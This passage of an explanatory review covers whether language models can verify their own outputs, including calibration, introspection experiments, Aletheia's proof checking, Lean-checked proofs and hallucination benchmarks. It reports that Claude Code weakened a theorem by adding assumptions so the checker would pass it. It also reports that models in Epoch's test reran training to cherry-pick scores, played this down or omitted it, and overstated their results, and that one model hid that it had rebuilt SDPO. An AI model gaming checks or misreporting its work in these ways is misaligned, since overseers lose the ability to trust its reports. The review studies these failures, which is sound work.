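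Dash and colleagues found weak evidence of wider transfer. Training Command R7B on instructions alone, with a separate model as judge, raised its MATH-500 score from 87.6% to 90.2%. But the model had learned to satisfy a judge, and nobody tested whether it had become a better judge itself. A direct test would train a model to catch its own errors in one subject, then count how many of its wrong answers it accepts in another subject without further training.

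Such a test would probably give different results for different kinds of error. Habits such as checking each step against its premises, or leaving an answer unchanged when no fault is found, could be useful in law or medicine as well as in algebra. They won't help with facts missing from the training data, such as obscure birthdays, where a model can at best detect that it lacks the fact.

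## Do models know when they are wrong?

To warn a user that it is guessing, a model needs some internal sign that its answer is likely to be wrong. Researchers have looked for one in the confidence models state and in the network's activity.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured calibration with the expected calibration error. They sorted a model's answers by confidence and divided them into ten groups of equal size. They then took the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged the ten differences.

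Here is an invented example with 100 answers in four groups:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 22 | 88% | 7 points |
| 85% | 25 | 17 | 68% | 17 points |
| 75% | 25 | 13 | 52% | 23 points |
| 65% | 25 | 8 | 32% | 33 points |

The calibration error is 20 points, which is bad, but the confidence is still informative. Someone who accepts only the answers in the two highest-confidence groups gets 39 right out of 50, or 78%, compared with 60% for all the answers.

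A model that gave 60% confidence to all of these answers would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates the two. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the model that always gives 60% and 0.74 for the model in the table. AUROC matters more for self-verification because poor calibration is easy to fix: anyone with a record of past answers can read "95%" as 88%, "85%" as 68%, and so on.

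### What the early models could predict

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models with up to 52 billion parameters judge their own answers, and used the probability a model gave to "True" as its confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. This advantage grew with model size. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, at least when the answers were short.

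The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. A model wrote 30 answers to each trivia question, and the share that were right was the training target for a score called P(IK), for "I know". When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model's score was 18%. The score rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although training had included no such articles.

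This ability carried over only partly to other tasks. The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) in the largest model:

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A high AUROC doesn't prove that a model can assess its own knowledge, because it may only have learned which questions are hard in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, that had the same architecture but different training text. On the 650 questions that only A got right, A's average score was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B got right, A's was 41% and B's was 48%. If the scores reflected difficulty alone, the two models should have given about the same score to each set.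 Each model gave the set it got right a higher score than the other model did, so some of the signal was specific to the model, but the difference was only about six points.

### Did post-training damage GPT-4's self-knowledge?

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and that post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Readers could easily conclude that tuning a model to please people destroys its knowledge of its own limits.

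But a model can become worse calibrated and still have information about which of its answers are right. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that models tuned on human feedback were badly overconfident, and that raising the temperature of the answer probabilities to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even. If there are two options, a confidence of 98% becomes 83%. The answers stay in the same order of confidence, so the change doesn't affect whatever ability the model had to separate right from wrong answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a similar fix, in which a small pretrained model helped to cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%.

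The effect also depends on the type of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained version and a version tuned to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a third version, also tuned on pairs of better and worse responses, was not. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-training improved both calibration and AUROC at every size tested in the Qwen3 family, the opposite of OpenAI's result.

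GPT-4's confidence was a better guide to its accuracy than GPT-3.5's. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on exam questions the models answered with about 96% confidence, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 55%.

### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency elsewhere

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. They tested ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without a chain of thought, so that the test would measure recall rather than reasoning. Each model estimated its chance of success before it answered.

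For every question, Yax and colleagues calculated two quantities from the probabilities that the model gave to the options. Accuracy is the probability of the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whether or not the favoured option is right:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options. H is the entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and log M when all the options are equally likely. These invented cases have four options:

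| Case | Right option | Wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 97% | 0.88 |
| Hesitates between two | 50% | 50%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Has no idea | 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Always picks the same wrong answer | 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.88 |

A model that knows the answer and a model that always makes the same mistake have the same consistency.

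Before training, the percentages that the models stated had almost no relation to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. Yax and colleagues then added a small set of trainable parameters to each model, along with a readout from its last layer, and trained both to predict accuracy. On topics left out of the training, the correlation rose to 0.73. (Some of this may come from reading a number directly from the network instead of asking for it in words.)

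The trained confidence tracked different things on different questions. On medical topics that Qwen3.5-9B had not trained on, such as ophthalmology, its confidence correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). The model was highly confident on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong answer. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, though its real accuracy was lower on many questions.

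In arithmetic, by contrast, the models' confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The new questions were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the models had already trained on harder multiplications and on additions and subtractions with one-digit numbers. The new questions were therefore much closer to the training data than ophthalmology was to the other medical topics. When models trained on arithmetic had to predict their accuracy in science or medicine, their confidence again followed consistency.

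Yax and colleagues tested this explanation on 38,581 individual questions. The less a question resembled the nearest training questions, the more closely the model's confidence matched its consistency rather than its accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so resemblance explains only part of the variation.

The models learned to follow consistency early in training. They learned how accurate they were on particular training questions only later, and in science and medicine this never extended to new topics. Yax and colleagues compare following consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model uses information about its own state, and following accuracy to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer questions. An observer who has seen a model's arithmetic results can predict its results on similar sums, but not on ophthalmology questions.

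The readout could have copied the answer probabilities, which the last layer contains, so Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with a readout from the middle of the network. Confidence still followed consistency, but most of its special link with accuracy in arithmetic disappeared. This suggests the network represents its own uncertainty well before it produces an answer.

### Errors that repeat

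Inconsistent answers are a good sign that a model is guessing. A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday will give many different dates when asked repeatedly. Checking for consistency fails when the model has learned something false. If it has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will answer "Sydney" as consistently as it would have answered "Canberra" had it learned the correct capital.

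Consider again the model that gets 60 of 100 questions right. Suppose 28 of its 40 wrong answers are scattered guesses and the other 12 are mistakes it makes every time. Even a perfect consistency test would pass those 12, so its false-pass rate would be 30%, and 83% of the answers it accepted would be right.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared each of two models' answers to 100 trivia questions with three more answers from the same model. One model made nine errors and the other made eight. All three extra answers agreed with the wrong answer for four of the first model's errors and two of the second's.

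Asking the models to state their confidence along with the answer worked much better than measuring agreement, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 compared with 0.765 and 0.790. Yax and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 before training, but this may be because their models were mostly small, received the questions as raw text instead of in the usual chat format, and had to state their confidence before answering. Meyer and colleagues' result also rests on only 17 errors. When they reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers, so a user who relies on a cut-off would sometimes accept or reject an answer because of the wording.

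### Familiar names

A model's stated confidence is an output like any other, so some researchers look for signs of uncertainty inside the network. Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, decides whether to answer a question about a person. They used features, which are patterns of internal activity they could match to recognisable concepts.

When researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when the model replies to a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress this group, and the model replies "basketball". The researchers tested this account by artificially activating the known-answer features for Batkin. The model then named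 a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess.

The model has an internal signal that affects whether it abstains, even though developers often use scoring rules that reward guessing. But the signal reflects whether the name is familiar, not whether the model has the right answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The familiarity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

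This kind of failure should be most common for names that a model has often seen with other facts. But the account is incomplete, because the interventions had to be unusually strong to have interesting effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### Detecting a planted thought

Familiarity features influence an answer whether or not the model can report on them. Introspection experiments test whether models can report on their internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the pattern of activity that represents a known concept to the network while the model was processing something else. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes this method as a kind of digital neurosurgery. The model had been told that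 a researcher might inject "thoughts", and it had to report whether it noticed one and what it was.

The best models noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the test was on "hard mode" because the models had never been trained on such a task and had to detect the concept within a single pass through the network. VentureBeat reported that the models probably invented many of the other details in their descriptions.

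Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, and that neither reported an injection when there was none. But noticing that something is unusual and naming the concept turned out to be separate abilities. An injected concept tends to come up in the model's reply to any question, so a model may name it correctly without having observed anything about itself.

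Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must be impossible to pass using only clues in the input, and must require the model to represent its own processing, not just the task. They re-examined two kinds of experiment and found neither convincing. In the first, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. In the second, models detected tampering with their internal activity but couldn't reliably distinguish it from changes to the input, so they may be detecting that something is odd without identifying where the oddity comes from.

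In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran a year's worth of injection experiments on many models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller concluded that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection in open models, and that companies with access to stronger closed models would have to show that those models are different.

Even a perfect score on these tests would prove little about whether a model can verify its own outputs, because an injected concept is neither right nor wrong. A model could correctly report that its internal activity represents Sydney and still wrongly answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

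### Information that is missing and information that goes unused

A model that makes an error may lack the information that it is wrong, or may have it and not use it, depending on the error. When a model is guessing, it usually has the information. Yax and colleagues found a usable sign of uncertainty inside the networks they studied, and it worked on topics outside the training. However, the percentages the untrained models gave for their confidence hardly reflected it.

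*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example of the same mismatch. A model correctly answered "lignite" when asked which type of coal is brown and fibrous, but when asked whether it knew the answer, it said no. After the model was trained to make such replies agree, it answered both questions correctly. One example can't show how common this is, but it does show that a model can also understate what it knows.

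The clearest evidence that models contain information they don't use comes from an injection experiment in *Latent Introspection* (2026). A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation, although its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection, which faded in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in such models, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The experiment tested whether the model could detect tampering rather than its own errors, but it shows that a signal inside a network can be lost before it reaches the output. Better training or prompts may recover such signals, as the engineering view predicts.

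Yax and colleagues suggest that when a model has firmly learned a false fact, the resulting errors "may not be detectable from the inside", because the model has access only to what it has learned, and a false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one. They cite evidence that people's confidence in what they see also tracks how consistent their judgments are more closely than how accurate they are.

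This may be too pessimistic for some errors, because the experiment didn't allow any reasoning. A model that always gives the same wrong solution to an equation can substitute the number back in and check whether the two sides match. The network's first response didn't contain that information, but the model could produce it with further reasoning. Comparing a false belief with other facts from the training text may likewise reveal a contradiction.

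If nothing else the model has learned contradicts an error, neither more reasoning nor a better readout of the network's internal state can reveal it. The model needs a reliable outside source. In the experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, correct hints raised the models' confidence more than incorrect ones did, but the incorrect hints still partly misled the models. Any system with the same false information and no way to check it would have the same problem, whether or not it is a Transformer.

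## What systems in use show

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is an agent for research mathematics that checks its own proofs before returning them. In *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, Luong and Mirrokni (2026) describe a generator that writes a candidate solution and a verifier that looks for flaws. If the verifier finds none, Aletheia returns the solution. If the flaws are minor, a reviser corrects them and the verifier checks again. If they are critical, the generator starts over. Aletheia can also stop and report that it found no solution.

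It runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini that reasons at length. It writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical English, so no program tests whether they are valid. Because it can search the web for published results, its checking isn't fully intrinsic.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

In early December 2025, Google ran Aletheia on the 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems still listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that 212 responses got past the verifier. Mathematicians set aside 12 of these as ambiguous and graded the other 200:

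| Grade | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of the proofs that passed the check were wrong. The false-pass rate was probably much lower, because it is a share of all wrong answers, including those the verifier stopped. If Aletheia's answers to the other 488 problems would all have been wrong, then 137 of 625 wrong answers passed, or 22%. That is close to the rate for the strict checker in the example of the hundred answers, whose passes were also mostly wrong when only one answer in ten was right.

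A single verdict may have been more reliable than the 22% figure suggests, because each retry gives a wrong proof another chance to pass, as in GPT-4's planning loop. If Aletheia made ten attempts at every problem it couldn't solve, a false-pass rate of 2.5% per attempt would produce about the same 22%.

The verifier was still useful, because the team did not have enough experts to grade 700 responses. Mathematicians who mostly weren't specialists in the relevant fields cut the 212 down to 27, and specialists examined those. Among the 13 successes, Aletheia had found five solutions in the literature and rediscovered three others. Only two complete solutions and three partial ones appeared to be new, and Feng and colleagues thought that none of the five would make a research paper on its own.

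The 50 correct but useless answers are a different kind of failure. Many came from technical terms, such as "convolution", that Aletheia took in a different sense from the one used on Bloom's site. Nobody had given it the site's list of conventions, so some of these mistakes came from missing information. But InfoQ's *Google's Aletheia Advances the State of the Art* (2026) quotes DeepMind's researchers, who also noticed that Aletheia tends to read an ambiguous question in whichever way makes it easiest to answer. A verifier that reads the question the same way will find nothing wrong with the proof.

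### FirstProof

Two months later Aletheia did much better on ten questions that mathematicians had answered in their own research but not yet published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, posted the questions and kept their answers encrypted for about a week. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of Aletheia, A and B, on different base models. Between them, the two versions solved six problems in the judgement of most of the experts consulted, although two of seven experts thought the proof for problem 8 incomplete. On the other four problems, both versions either reported "No solution found" or ran out of time. (Running out of time doesn't require the system to know that it has failed, and the report doesn't separate the two outcomes.)

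The score of six counts the better answer to each problem, as chosen by people. Each version of Aletheia returned six answers. Version A's proof for problem 7 was fatally flawed, and its proof for problem 8 was inadequate. Version B answered problem 5 under an outdated definition. The other 9 of the 12 answers were right.

Problem 7 took about ten times as much computation as anything Aletheia had tried before, partly because the verifier kept rejecting proofs. B produced a correct proof, but A's relied on a rule about Euler characteristics (numbers that describe the shape of a space) that holds only under certain finiteness conditions, which the proof never established. As a last check, Google had Gemini 3 Deep Think act as a journal referee. It rejected an answer from B to problem 3 that would otherwise have been sent out. It judged A's proof for problem 7 fixable, but the revised version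 it returned still had the fatal flaw.

Other models could find that flaw. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checking agent built on GPT-5.4 that marked A's proof as flawed because the faulty claim contradicted the text immediately around it.

Aletheia's answers on FirstProof were more accurate than the December version's, which Feng and colleagues see as promising, but the verifier may not have improved. The next table counts an answer as right only if it addresses the intended question, and assumes that every answer Aletheia withheld would have been wrong.

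| | Erdős problems | FirstProof, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Returned and right | 13 | 9 |
| Returned and wrong | 187 | 3 |
| Nothing returned | 488 | 8 |
| Share of returned answers that are right | 6.5% | 75% |
| Share of wrong answers returned | 28% | 27% |

On this rough estimate, Aletheia let through the same share of its wrong answers both times, and returned better answers in February because it could solve more of the problems. But with only 11 wrong answers, three of which passed, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 61%, so the verifier could have become much better or somewhat worse.

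OpenAI also overestimated its results at first. InfoQ reports that the company counted six solutions by an internal model, with some human help in choosing among attempts, then cut the number to five when the proof for problem 2 turned out to be flawed.

*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers made the next round a formal benchmark with graded solutions. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that referees accepted six of that system's proofs and rejected two. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the Ansatz system passed all ten problems. However, a model gave nine of those passes, and the tenth was for a partial result, so Ansatz's perfect score is weaker evidence than ProofCouncil's six acceptances from expert referees.

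### Proofs that a program has checked

A proof checker such as Lean would have rejected A's proof for problem 7, because Lean doesn't accept the use of a rule unless the proof establishes the rule's conditions. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced Lean-checked proofs of several famous conjectures, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems, and VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the question whether P equals NP. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes others. In November, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note.

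A proof of that length is too long for anyone to referee by reading, but Lean's checking program, called the kernel, can check it instead. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the kernel's approval means the formal statement follows from the declared axioms and definitions. This holds whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however many attempts failed before it.

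The kernel can't determine whether the formal statement matches what people meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this when writing a theorem about differences may prove something other than what they intended. A reader therefore has to check the statement and every definition it depends on, even if the proof needs no reading.

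In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Liu reports that mathematicians disagree about whether the formal statement faithfully captures the informal one. Running Lean again can't settle this, because the disagreement is about the statement the kernel was given to check.

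Sometimes the error is in the original question. Aletheia found a correct, non-trivial solution to Erdős problem 75 as it appeared on Bloom's site. The site had copied the problem accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts found that Erdős hadn't written down the question he intended. Lean would have accepted a formal version of Aletheia's proof, because it doesn't check whether a problem is the one its author intended. It also doesn't check whether a result is new. Aletheia solved problem 397, as did GPT-5.2 Pro combined with the proving system Aristotle, but the problem turned out to be nearly the same as a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

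People may also learn little from a formal proof. Aristotle's proof of problem 728 existed only in Lean, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that this makes it easier to trust but hard to digest. The paper therefore explains the proof in ordinary language. ChatGPT wrote many of the words, and the paper warns that the explanation may contain mistakes.

### Weakening the theorem

A model that writes both the statement and the proof can pass the checker by making the statement easier to prove. Ilin (2026) recorded this in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, over ten days of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The theorem describes the steady states of a charged plasma. Claude Code wrote all the Lean code, more than 10,000 lines, and Ilin supervised it with 229 prompts.

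When Claude Code couldn't prove an intermediate result, it often added that result to the theorem as an assumption. Suppose the goal is to prove that A implies C, by way of B. An agent that gets stuck on B can prove "if A and B, then C" instead. Lean accepts this as a complete proof, so the agent can report that it has finished even though it never proved that A implies B. By the fourth day the theorem had 42 assumptions, most of which Claude Code should have proved. The final version has 12.

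In Lean, the word "sorry" marks a step as unproved. Ilin made it a rule that a "sorry" was better than an unnecessary assumption, because it leaves the gap visible. Counting the remaining "sorry" marks is the obvious way to measure progress, but it rewards the agent for hiding gaps behind assumptions.

When told to act as a hostile reviewer, Claude Code found some of these faults itself, identifying false and unnecessary assumptions. Aristotle, which Ilin used to prove intermediate results, disproved 28 of the 220 statements submitted to it. An expert reviewer still found an error in a definition after the project was supposedly complete. Expert reviewers also suggested proving that the 12 assumptions can all hold at once, since otherwise the theorem would be true but apply to nothing.

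A system that writes a proof and runs a checker verifies its own output if Lean counts as part of the system. The model alone doesn't, since Lean's kernel is an external checker that would give the same result for a proof by anyone else. Kambhampati and colleagues recommended this arrangement in 2024, with a model that proposes answers and a sound critic that decides whether to accept them. Lean-checked proofs are therefore consistent with both their view and the engineering view.

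They do count against the more pessimistic view that models can't make good use of a checker's feedback. To produce millions of lines that Lean accepts, a model has to work out why a proof was rejected and change the right part of it, rather than guess until something passes. The model or a person still has to judge whether the theorem is the intended one, and Claude Code did this badly until Ilin intervened.

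### Write-ups that overstate the results

Much of the work people would like to delegate has no checker like Lean. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch compared the models' methods with SDPO, a technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

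Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and parts of it broke the rules of the task. Adjusted for both problems, the figure was 15%. Both write-ups still made the work look successful. They described in detail mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods the models had based them on.

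The models also repeated nearly identical training runs and used the best results. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean, even when the method does nothing. A program that rechecked the scores would find no error, because each score correctly measures one run, but the claim that the method caused the improvement would still be wrong.

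According to the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Better error detection wouldn't have prevented this, because the models had already detected the problem. Owen and Bye leave open whether it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whichever it was, a reader of the write-up still needs someone to check everything.

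Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention this in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Similar behaviour occurs outside Epoch's test. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its published assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that the model sometimes cheats.

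### Guessing and declining to answer

Factual questions allow a simpler measurement, because a model that doesn't know the answer can decline to give one. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, this corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, so a well-calibrated model would still answer some questions wrongly.

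The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. It measures how often the model answers when it should have declined, so it is close to a false-pass rate for the model's judgement of its own knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%.

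The most knowledgeable model isn't the most cautious one. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right answers and a net score of 67. This implies about 12 wrong answers in 100, and a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. The next table compares it with an invented model that knows less but guesses less:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score | Hallucination rate | Right, of answers right or wrong |
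|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (implied) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% | 87% |
| Cautious model (invented) | 70 | 1 | 29 | 69 | 3% | 99% |

Someone who can look up what the model doesn't know may well prefer the cautious one.

However, a model can get a low hallucination rate just by declining to answer often, so a low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon is a more convincing case. It also had the highest net score on the test in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so it can't have been declining nearly everything.

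Differences this large between leading models suggest that confident guessing depends heavily on developers' choices. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's overall gain to fewer hallucinations. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models' net scores were only slightly above zero. A year later, Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a harder version that excluded the questions most models could already answer.

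### Verifiable and open-ended work

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports this with two case studies. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research projects, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected the agents' results.

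Tests on ordinary office work also show the gap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average when graded by the standards Epoch applies to people. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee. These results are weaker evidence about whether the gap is growing. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the same open-ended tasks over several generations of models.

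Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is growing. He looks at the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, and compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with the companies' internal figures. The extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

The main counterevidence comes from AI research itself, which is open-ended. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. It observed no bottleneck that would stop this. If models were hopeless at work that programs can't check, one might expect such a bottleneck to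 have appeared.

Both sides could be right, because research at Anthropic combines work that tests can check with work that requires open-ended judgment. Models can write code and run experiments, while people decide which questions to pursue and which results to believe. This arrangement can speed up research even if models don't judge open-ended work well.

The engineering view would also predict a gap of this kind. Developers can train a model on millions of tasks that a program grades, and when the model is in use it can run a program to catch its mistakes. On an open-ended task, the model has had less training and has to rely on its own judgement. The fixed-limit view predicts a gap too, but one that remains however much developers train models to judge such work.

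The line between work that software can check and work that an expert must check can also move. Until recently, a long proof usually needed an expert reader, but now a model can often write it in Lean, which checks it automatically. METR's report on recent models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), notes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

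### Comparing systems that differ in everything

The sequence from the Erdős study to the Riemann hypothesis is not good evidence that self-verification improved, because the base models, the tools, the amount of computation and the problems all changed along the way. Between December and February alone, Google changed Aletheia's base models and the way its parts work together, and gave it questions that all had known answers. Aletheia's two FirstProof versions come closest to a controlled comparison, since they were the same agent on different base models. The version with the newer model got four answers right and the other got five, but each ran only once, which is too little to conclude anything.

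On the second FirstProof batch, ProofCouncil solved six problems, and a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of the nine that were analysed. ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem and the single query about $12. The same money would have paid for about 29 queries to GPT-5.5 Pro per problem, so we can't credit the two extra solutions to better checking without testing how many problems those repeated attempts would solve.

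In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems. Liu reports that about half were unverified at release, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised 14. Those 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the total, don't establish an error rate, because few people could have read 722 research papers in a few days. A system that discards its failures well is valuable, but the released manuscripts don't show how many good proofs this one discarded along with them.

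Liu's own examples show how much the way a check is organised can matter. OSVerify, a system from Liu's circle of collaborators, has one agent propose errors in a proof and another test whether each is real. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, it found an error in a number theory paper that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and the newer GPT-6 Astra had missed over 12 rounds of review. In each of 11 OpenAI preprints, it also found mistakes that OpenAI's model had overlooked. Liu chose these cases to illustrate the system's strengths, so they can't show how often OSVerify misses an error or reports one that isn't there.

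## What became of the failures recorded in GPT-3 and GPT-4

Researchers have given later models some of the same tests that GPT-3 and GPT-4 failed. The models differ in size, training and the amount of computation they use, but because the task is the same, these comparisons are more informative than comparisons of systems working on different problems.

### Planning

GPT-4 did especially badly at planning. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested several models on 600 Blocksworld problems from the PlanBench benchmark, each with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved about 35% of them, and LLaMA 3.1 405B, the best ordinary language model, solved 62.6%. No ordinary language model solved even 5% of the problems when they were disguised with misleading names.

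In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Because the disguised wording might have been in its training data, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote another version with random strings as names. o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems, while earlier models had solved none.

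On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 moves, o1-preview's score fell to 23.6%. It recognised 27 of 100 problems with impossible goals as impossible, whereas earlier models had generally recognised none. It still wrote full plans for 54 of the 100, although following any of those plans to the end would have shown that the plan did not reach the goal.

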